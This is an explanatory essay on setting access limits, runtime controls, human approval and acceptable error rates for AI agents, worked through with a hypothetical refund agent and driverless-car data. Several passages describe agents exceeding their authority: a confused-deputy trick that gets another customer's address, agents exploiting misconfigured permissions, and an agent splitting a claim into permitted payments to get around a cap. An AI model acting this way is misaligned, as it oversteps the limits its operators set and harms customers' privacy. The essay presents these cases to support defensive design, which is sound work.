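NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. One reason is the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone without access tricks a program that has it. A customer might tell the refund agent that she is handling her sister's return and needs the address on the order. An agent with access to every order may believe her and disclose the address. If the agent has only the authority that the logged-in customer can delegate, and a fixed rule decides each request for data, the system refuses even if the agent believes her.

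The tenets are a starting blueprint, and no trial has yet shown how much they reduce leaks. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans demonstrations and a practical guide, and still invites comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Organisations don't have to wait for this work, since NIST says tightly restricted, changeable credentials are already available. But it warns that modern authorisation systems don't automatically prevent overly broad access.

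### Checking actions as they happen

Permissions set in advance can't cover every case. The shop may allow refunds of up to $200 but want to stop a fourth refund to the same customer in a week. A *runtime control* checks an action when the agent attempts it and either allows or blocks it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, covers such controls in a framework called SAFR. Hsu and colleagues describe SAFR as more prescriptive than their own draft, which records the limits an institution has chosen and tests whether they work. Their draft leaves the institution and its regulators to decide which limits are sensible, so it would confirm that the shop had a working daily cap whether the cap was $15,000 or $1.5 million. Prescriptive rules can exclude a useless cap, but they may fit unusual businesses badly.

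### How limits fail

People can set a limit incorrectly. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that specifies read-only access when the agent's credential also allows changes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shop's restriction on customer records doesn't work. If a fault then made the agent request the wrong record every time, the expected loss would be 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a day. The same 1% chance that the payment cap doesn't work would add less than $2,000 to the expected loss from a fault that paid $200 on every request. The shop should therefore spend more effort checking the restriction on records than checking the payment cap.

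A capable agent may find mistakes in the limits set on it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST, NSA and CISA, in their October guidance, told organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Clerks with no reason to look for an unlocked payroll file might not notice it for years, but a persistent agent could open it on its first day.

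Limits on an agent can become outdated when the agent changes. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, uses the term "identity drift" for cases where an agent's capabilities change but its authorisation stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. For example, an agent's database login might allow any query, although its software can send only one kind. If an update lets the agent write its own queries, the same login gives it access to the whole database.

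Several permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so together they do something none could do alone. A single agent can do this too, for instance by splitting a $350 claim into two payments that are each permitted. Testing every combination of tools becomes impractical, since 12 tools make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, even ignoring the sequence in which they are used. Limiting the result is easier. If the payment system never refunds more than $200 on one order, the agent cannot get around that limit by splitting the claim, whichever tools it uses.

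### What tight limits cost

Every limit that blocks bad actions is likely to block some useful ones. If the shop's limits send 400 of its 1,000 daily requests to people, it still needs eight of its 20 clerks. If errors are spread evenly across requests, the saving on ordinary errors falls from $300 to $180 a day.

A less obvious drawback of restricting records is that the agent can miss fraud spread across accounts. If it sees only one customer's orders, it can't notice that ten accounts are claiming for the same broken lamp. The shop could add a separate fraud check that returns only a warning, which would recover part of the benefit of wider access without showing the agent the other accounts.

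Restricted agents can still be worth having. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 83% of the practitioners who had compared their agent with other software or human work preferred the agent. Their projects had survived, so the figure probably overstates the benefit for a typical company.

Limits also can't make an agent do its job well. If the refund agent rejected every claim, it would stay under every cap and disclose nothing, but customers would lose about $12,000 a day in refunds they were due. The shop therefore still has to test the agent's decisions, which is easier than testing for rare leaks because a few thousand requests are enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from the clerks' 3%.

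### Who the shop has to trust instead

With good limits, the shop depends less on the agent and more on the people who set and check them. An engineer has to connect the lookup tool to the customer's login, and a manager has to choose the cap. If the shop buys the payment software, it also relies on the vendor to enforce that cap.

Trusting a limit instead of the agent is usually a good exchange, because a limit is easier to check. A hundred trials of an AI agent without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A simple access rule has few distinct cases, so engineers can read its code and test each one. For example, they can log in as one customer, request another's order and see whether the system refuses. Unlike the agent, the people responsible for the rule can also answer for their mistakes.

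But relying on limits instead of trusting each agent concentrates trust in shared software. Hsu and colleagues warn that when a company builds many agents on one platform, an overly broad credential template gives every agent the same excessive access. Separate assessments of the individual agents might all miss this problem. They therefore propose assessing the platform itself, with software that holds every agent to a maximum level of autonomy and a fixed set of actions. If a single agent exceeded those limits, that would disprove the claim that the platform enforces them for every agent.

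The person who checks a limit shouldn't be the one who set it, because an engineer who misunderstood which records the agent needs will probably repeat the mistake in the test. The check should also cover the live configuration, since a correct policy document doesn't protect anyone if the agent's login still gives access to every customer's file.

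## Does human approval make an agent safe to use?

Limits can't stop a wrong refund that falls within them. If the refund agent pays $60 for a lamp that arrived intact, the payment is below the $200 limit and goes to the right card, so no cap or access rule blocks it. A clerk who read the claim first might catch the mistake. Many organisations therefore have a person approve an agent's actions before they take effect, which is level 2 on the scale that Hsu and colleagues use.

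A clerk is unlikely to share all the agent's weaknesses, so she can catch errors that a second copy of the agent would repeat. She can also object to something the policy doesn't cover, such as a fifth claim for the same parcel. If she approves a bad refund, the shop has someone who can explain the decision and answer for it.

Whether human approval makes an agent safer depends on the reviewer having the time, information and power to refuse. If the approval screen shows only a name and an amount, and the reviewer's manager complains whenever the queue grows, approval adds little safety and mostly shifts blame away from the people who set up the agent.

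### What a reviewer is worth

The agent gets 20 of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each decision needs about 5.6 hours a day. How much her review helps depends on how many of the 20 errors she catches.

| Errors caught | Errors left per day | Cost of those errors | Saved per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | $60 | $97 |
| 30% | 14 | $420 | $32 |

If she also wrongly rejects 1% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about ten errors a day. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors removes 18, so she still reduces the total, but one who catches 30% removes only six, and the shop would make fewer mistakes without her.

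The difference is larger for leaks. If the agent tried to send out another customer's data once in 1,000 requests, a reviewer who caught 90% of these leaks would cut the rate to 1 in 10,000, the same as the clerks'. A reviewer who caught 30% would let through leaks costing $3,500 a day on average. To catch any leaks, the reviewer has to see the agent's full reply to the customer, because they won't appear on a screen that shows only the payment.

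### Why people check less as the system improves

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers typically automate the routine work and leave a person responsible for abnormal conditions. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her first irony, the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Operators have to deal with whatever the machine can't, but they get less practice.

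One difficulty is staying attentive. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary of Bainbridge's paper, quotes her point that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Reviewing refunds is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply directly. But the shop's reviewer still sees an error only about once every 17 minutes. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.2%, she would see one about every three hours. If the agent leaked data as rarely as the clerks do, she would see a leak once in ten days of reviewing.

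Relying on people to approve an agent's proposals can also erode their skill. Operators learn how a process works by running it and seeing the results, so someone who only supervises gradually loses that knowledge. After a year of approving proposals, a clerk may be worse at judging a disputed gift card than when she settled such claims herself. The shop could have clerks decide some claims before they see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, but it keeps them in practice and makes their judgement more independent.

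Researchers call insufficient checking of an automated system *automation complacency*. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A clerk who approves an agent's refunds while answering the phone is therefore at particular risk. Both experts and novices in these experiments became complacent, so hiring experienced reviewers won't remove the problem.

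A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated it from complacency by studying the first failure after a long run of correct performance. The automation either gave incorrect advice, which tests for automation bias, or gave none when it should have, which tests for complacency. An approval screen is poorly suited to catching the second kind of failure. If the agent doesn't notice that a thief has taken over an account, the reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary refund, with no warning.

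These effects can make a better agent less safe. Suppose an update halves the agent's errors from 20 a day to ten, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of them instead of 90%. Seven errors a day then get through, up from two. At that catch rate, the agent would have to make fewer than three errors a day for the shop to end up with no more uncaught errors than before.

Some complacency is reasonable, though. If the agent made only two errors a day, even a perfect reviewer would save the shop less than $11 an hour on ordinary errors. Unless the reviewer also catches leaks, the shop should stop reviewing everything and admit that it has stopped.

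### An experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether people read what they approve. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before taking actions such as running a command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

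Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may mean that people stop reading the prompts, but testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

An AI classifier that automatically blocks risky actions stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. If testers had been just as likely to refuse the commands the classifier allowed as the ones it blocked, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

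Anthropic published these results while making the automated check its default, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers did badly. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, and the shop's clerks would be judging refunds, which they understand well. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor predictor of what the clerks would catch, but it is good evidence that an approval step can do almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

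### How people supervise agents at work

People also ask for fewer approvals as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

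Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The study didn't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments, which researchers would need to know to settle the question. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

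The same study examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. This is an upper limit, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they didn't. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. The data come from one provider, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering.

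Review can also become less thorough when agents produce more work than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

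By the end, the monthly volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
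| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers have a fixed amount of careful attention and handle the extra work with quick approvals. But a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

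Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, security incidents and maintenance problems, so He and colleagues are cautious about concluding that much of the human review had been unnecessary or that automated review replaced it well. The measures are better at ruling out a sudden collapse in quality than a slow decline. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other firms might have handled the extra work differently.

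Neither study can tell how many errors reviewers missed. To find that out, an organisation needs to know which proposals were wrong.

### How to tell checking from clicking

The time a reviewer takes is the easiest part of human approval to measure. If careful clerks need at least eight seconds to read a claim and most approvals arrive within two, most claims are being approved without a proper reading. A slow approval is weaker evidence that the clerk did read the claim, since the clerk may have been doing something else.

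The share of proposals that reviewers edit or refuse is also useful, but only alongside the agent's error rate. Six refusals a day could come from a careless reviewer of an agent that makes 20 errors, or from a careful reviewer of one that makes seven. A perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve 98% of its decisions, because 98% are right. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and suggests that many click by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this. In the same data, users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which is a better clue. People seem to engage more with a whole plan than with a stream of small permission requests, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

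The most direct way to test reviewers is to insert harmless wrong proposals and count how many they catch. Software must block these proposals from taking effect, even if a reviewer approves them. A few are enough to detect a serious problem. With ten inserted proposals, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors has about a 93% chance of catching at least eight, while a reviewer who catches 30% will almost never catch that many.

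The shop can also use inserted errors to estimate how many real ones get through. If reviewers catch 30% of the inserted errors and find six real ones a day, the agent is probably making about 20 real errors a day, of which about 14 reach customers.

The shop could also use this method to avoid testing the agent for leaks on 30,000 requests. It could instead show that the agent leaks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, which takes 3,000 requests without a leak. It would also need to show that reviewers miss fewer than a tenth of leaks, which takes about 30 inserted leaks with none missed. With 95% confidence in each result, the shop can be at least 90% confident in both.

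That shortcut fails if the inserted leaks are easier to spot than real ones, or if reviewers are more alert during the test than six months later. Clerks may learn to recognise staged errors, much as AI models recognise tests. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work.

### Classifying a deployment by its approval logs

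To claim level 2, the draft by Hsu and colleagues says a bank needs approval logs indicating that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. The draft also calls for tests with inserted errors, a second look at a sample of reviews, and evidence about whether the screen identifies the record at stake and the consequences of approving. Hsu and colleagues would use this evidence to decide whether a deployment is really at level 2, or at level 3 because its reviewers approve by reflex.

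An organisation that reclassifies a deployment as level 3 must then measure whether the agent asks for help at the right times, how long a person takes to respond and regain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A deployment that has slipped from level 2 to level 3 may do badly on these tests, because its designers assumed a person would check everything and may never have built a way for the agent to ask for help.

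The draft sets no thresholds for these measures, and the right thresholds probably differ between fields. Outside assessors can't solve this problem with laboratory tests, because they can learn how a deployment's staff behave only from the logs of that deployment.

Managers could also use the logs against those staff. Hsu and colleagues say that the measures need labour protections and safeguards against punitive misuse. Punishment would be unfair to clerks with an impossible workload, and it would also distort the data. A clerk worried about a low refusal rate could reject a few good claims, and one worried about fast approvals could wait ten seconds before clicking. Their numbers would improve, but customers would wait longer and some would lose refunds they were due.

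The shop could avoid most of this by telling clerks that it inserts errors, reporting the results for the whole team, and responding to a low catch rate with shorter shifts or a clearer screen. If one clerk misses nearly everything while her colleagues do well, her manager still has a reason to talk to her. If they all miss the same errors, the problem is more likely to be the job than the clerks.

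### What to approve

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence on complacency supports its doubts about approving every action. Monitoring works only if there is time to intervene. A programmer can stop an agent that has been editing files for ten minutes, but a refund that takes a second is complete before a clerk can interrupt it.

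The shop has at least three options, leaving aside any oversight the law requires. The table assumes that errors are spread evenly across decisions and that reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see.

| What clerks check | Time per day | Ordinary errors left | Defensible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision, in advance | 5.6 hours | 2 | Volume is low, or the agent is new and errs often enough to keep reviewers alert |
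| Only the 300 payments, in advance | 1.7 hours | About 15 | Staff can easily correct the remaining errors |
| A random 50 decisions, afterwards | 17 minutes | About 19 | Errors are cheap and reversible |

Approving every refund is easier to defend if the shop divides the work. For example, eleven clerks could each review refunds for half an hour a day. They should approve each refund as a whole, because approving each of its 20 steps separately would take 20,000 clicks a day, and each click would get far less attention.

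Approving only irreversible actions gives reviewers more time for each. If the shop kept the full 5.6 hours of review, they would have 67 seconds per payment instead of 20. Most of the remaining errors would be wrongly refused claims, which the shop can still pay if the customer complains, though some customers won't complain. This approach could save even more work elsewhere, because Anthropic's February study classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. But if the agent writes its own emails, reviewers would have to approve those too, because emails are also hard to take back. The shop could avoid this by limiting the agent to fixed templates filled in from the customer's own order.

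Checking a sample prevents few errors, but it can quickly reveal a rise in the error rate. If a gift-card promotion raised the agent's errors to 300 a day, a daily sample of 50 would contain about 15 of them, and the clerks would notice on the first day. A sample is nearly useless against rare leaks. If the agent leaked data once every ten days, clerks who checked 5% of its work would find a leak about once every 200 days.

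## How good must an agent be before it is used?

Limits and human approval reduce the harm the refund agent can do, but some of its errors will still reach customers. The shop has to decide how many it will accept. Engineers who build railways, mines, dams and aircraft have long faced the same decision. They mostly use one of four rules, which can lead to different decisions about the same system.

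### Four rules for setting a threshold

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. For driverless cars, the existing system is human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives their death rate in the United States as 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. GAMAB protects the public from a new system that is less safe than the old one, but if the old system was dangerous, the new one can be just as dangerous and still pass.

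Aviation regulators set a fixed maximum error rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 27 years to fly a billion hours. A fixed maximum gives everyone the same minimum protection, regardless of what the new system replaces or how much money it saves. But regulators may then reject a system that is safer than the one people already use.

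British law requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. Britain's safety regulator also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP is the only one of the four rules that requires a company to keep improving a system that is already fairly safe.

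Cost-benefit analysis allows a project if its benefits exceed its expected losses. The US Flood Control Act of 1936 applied this test to flood defences and counted benefits to anyone. The US Department of Transportation now uses the test for road safety, and for 2023 it valued preventing one death at $13.2 million. A $20 million crash barrier would therefore fail if engineers expected it to prevent one death, but pass if they expected two. The method gets the most benefit from a limited budget, but it doesn't consider who benefits and who gets hurt.

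### The refund agent under each rule

The clerks' errors cost the shop an average of $1.40 per request: $0.90 for ordinary errors (3% of $30) and $0.50 for serious ones (1 in 10,000 of $5,000). The agent's ordinary errors cost only $0.60. That leaves $0.80 per request for serious errors before the agent becomes more expensive than the clerks, so on average cost alone it may make serious errors at up to 1.6 in 10,000. In general, the break-even rate is

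clerks' serious error rate + (saving on other errors per request ÷ cost of a serious error).

An agent at the break-even rate would leak data about every six days, compared with every ten days for the clerks. Over a year, it would make 3,650 fewer ordinary errors but expose about 22 more customers.

| Rule | How the shop might apply it | Highest rate of serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good overall | Errors cost no more in total than the clerks' errors | 1.6 in 10,000 |
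| At least as good on serious errors (a floor) | No more serious errors than the clerks make | 1 in 10,000 |
| Fixed maximum | A limit that ignores the clerks' record | For example, 1 in 100,000 |
| ALARP | Add safeguards until the next one costs grossly more than it saves | No single number |
| Benefits exceed losses | Count savings on wages too, here an invented $2 per request | 5.6 in 10,000 |

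The acceptable leak rate depends heavily on which benefits the shop counts. If it counts the wages it saves, as in the last row, it can justify an agent that leaks data more than five times as often as the clerks. The shop keeps those savings, but customers bear much of the harm from leaks.

ALARP differs because it applies to safeguards. Suppose the agent leaks data as often as the clerks, at a cost of $500 a day, and a filter that costs $400 a day would halve the leaks. The filter would save only $250 a day, so it fails a cost-benefit test. If "grossly more" means three times as much, ALARP still requires the filter, because it costs less than $750, three times the saving. A second $400 filter that halved the remaining leaks would save only $125 a day, so the shop could leave it out. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so it is open to dispute.

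### Floors and averages

An agent with a serious error rate of 1.3 in 10,000 would cost less than the clerks but would not meet the floor. Each year, it would leak data about 11 more times than the clerks and save $109,500 on ordinary errors. An economist could reasonably call refusing it wasteful, because the shop would in effect be paying about $10,000 to prevent each leak, twice what it estimates a leak costs.

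One defence of the floor is that it stops a well-measured saving from outweighing a poorly measured risk. The shop knows the cost of a wrong refund and the agent's ordinary error rate much better than it knows the cost of a leak and the leak rate. Most leaked addresses do little harm, but one might reach a violent former partner. If the true average cost were $50,000 per leak, the break-even rate would fall to 1.06 in 10,000, almost the same as the floor.

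More accurate refunds and data leaks also affect different customers. A floor stops the shop from improving service for most customers by exposing the data of a few more often. This argument is weaker for errors that staff can correct, such as underpaying a refund by $5. The shop could sensibly use a floor for leaks, compare costs for ordinary errors, and use ALARP to decide which safeguards to add.

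### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the most developed example of a machine replacing people in work where mistakes can kill. Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organisation RAND, calculated that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The shop's 30,000 requests come from the same calculation. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

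Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, researchers would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers could demonstrate a 20% improvement in reported injuries in 161 million miles.

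Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish the cars' safety before release. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, accepted the conclusion but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. But a fleet that large would almost certainly be in public use already, so most of the evidence would come after the decision to release it.

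Real fleets have since produced much of that evidence. Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 82% fewer |
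| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

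Waymo has a stake in these results, but it must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, and it publishes data that others can use to check its calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than people and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin their rate was 4% higher than people's, though the Austin sample was small.

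These results provide little evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for them, because companies must report crashes but don't have to report how far their cars have driven. Waymo's average also combines many versions of its software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one.

### Which human drivers should count?

Comparing an agent with people requires accurate figures for people. IIHS estimates that drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, whereas a robotaxi company must report even small ones. IIHS reviewed 736 public-road crashes involving automated driving and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing the raw totals would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

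Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes to allow for the 32% that it says go unreported. Without this adjustment, its estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Location matters even more. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the streets where it operates have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. The same robotaxi could look excellent compared with drivers in San Francisco but mediocre compared with those in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. It can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

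People also disagree about whether the average driver is the right benchmark. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and one could argue that a machine should have to match a sober, attentive one. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing current driving, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to serious-injury crashes, excluding those crashes without subtracting any miles would lower the human rate from 0.21 to about 0.12 per million miles, still around eleven times Waymo's.

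Human drivers of newer cars are another possible baseline, since those cars have better safety features. An insurance study by Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent models. The choice of baseline hardly matters when the difference is this large, but it could reverse the conclusion for a system that is only 10% better than people, as many AI agents may be.

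The safety record of human drivers also changes. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because car design improved. The shop should likewise compare its agent with clerks who have the best available tools. If restricting access to customer records would also make the clerks leak less, the agent shouldn't get credit for that restriction.

### Do people demand more of machines?

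Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people, varying the level of traffic risk and measuring how many respondents found each level acceptable. According to ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride*, respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as conventional ones. With a global road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000, this implies an acceptable rate of about three to five deaths per 100,000.

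Liu described the results as "not conclusive" in *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, an interview about the survey. In four further studies by Liu, Wang and Vincent in China and South Korea, participants in both countries again required vehicles to be four to five times as safe, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But these are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently when a cheap robotaxi is available.

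Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% fewer accidents. Waymo would meet this standard for injury crashes, according to both its own figures and those of IIHS, but not for police-reportable crashes, where the reduction was 68%. If the shop's customers wanted the same margin for data leaks, the agent could leak at most once in 40,000 to 50,000 requests, and the shop would need four or five months without a leak to show that it met this limit.

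One argument for meeting the demand is that a safety margin protects people against measurement errors. A system that seems five times as safe as people is probably still safer if the human baseline is wrong by half. The margin also allows for faults shared by every copy of a machine, which a good average record may not reveal. People may also reasonably care about more than the number of accidents, including whether they had any control over the risk and whether someone can be held responsible for the harm.

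The argument against requiring machines to be much safer than people is that a person who dies in a crash is no better off because a human caused it. If regulators reject a car that is twice as safe as a human driver because the public wants one that is five times as safe, people will die in crashes that the car would have avoided. The public's demand for extra safety may also come partly from unfamiliarity and fade as people use the machines. A permanent law based on that demand would then enforce a preference the public no longer had.

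If the margin allows for uncertainty, regulators should reduce it as evidence accumulates. But if it exists because people think a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a human driver, better evidence about crash rates won't change their minds.

### What it costs to wait

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if regulators waited for nearly perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

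| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saves about 520,000 more lives, partly because the cars start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. They also improve by driving, so they become about 90% safer than people by 2035. Early introduction saves more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says he had no influence on the research.

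The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers when they go on sale, which would be hard to verify. Demonstrating a 10% lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used in earlier work. Regulators who followed the early scenario would therefore be guessing, and if the cars turned out to be less safe than human drivers, more people would die until the cars improved.

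Public reaction could also change the result. Kalra warned that one crash by a relatively safe car could cause a backlash that stops the industry, which might lead to the most deaths in the long run. She thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

The ethical objection to early deployment is that it can harm people who didn't agree to the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless car, but the pedestrian crossing in front of it has no say. If an immature car kills her, the lives that later versions save will be other people's. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents the choice as a trade between smaller short-term risks and larger long-term gains, but some of the people who bear the risks may never share in the gains.

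Supporters of early use can reply that pedestrians don't agree to being hit by drunk drivers either. Delay also harms people without their consent, though its victims are harder to name. So consent alone can't decide between the two policies. But failing to prevent a death is still different from causing one with a product sold for profit.

A minimum safety standard for each group that bears the risk would answer part of the objection. Regulators could require that driverless cars injure no more pedestrians and no more cyclists per mile than human drivers do, even if the cars are safer overall. Waymo's cars would pass easily, according to the company's figures. A car that protected its passengers well but hit more pedestrians than human drivers do would fail. Somebody still has to choose the groups and the limits, which is why the engineer Philip Koopman treats who decides as the main ethical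 issue. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) also asks what data the decision rests on.

Waiting costs the shop money but doesn't endanger lives. If the agent leaks data no more often than the clerks, each month of delay costs $9,000 in avoidable ordinary errors. If it leaks data once in 1,000 requests, using it for a month costs $126,000 more than keeping the clerks. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and nobody would notice the leaks before the end of the month. Waiting a month to find out is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 7% chance that the agent leaks at the higher rate. The shop also has less reason than a carmaker to learn from real customers, because the vendor can improve the agent on saved requests while the clerks keep working.

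### Autonomy and irreversible harm

An agent's acceptable error rate should depend on how many of its errors someone catches in time. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because a programmer reviews the output before using it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

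The shop can calculate the difference:

highest acceptable error rate for the agent = highest acceptable rate of harm ÷ share of errors that get through.

With a floor of one leak in 10,000 requests, this gives:

| Review of the agent's replies | Share of leaks that get through | Agent's highest acceptable leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks catch 90% of leaks | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Clerks catch 30% of leaks | 70% | 1 in 7,000 |
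| No review | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

If the shop stops reviewing replies because the agent has done well, it also has to raise the standard the agent must meet.

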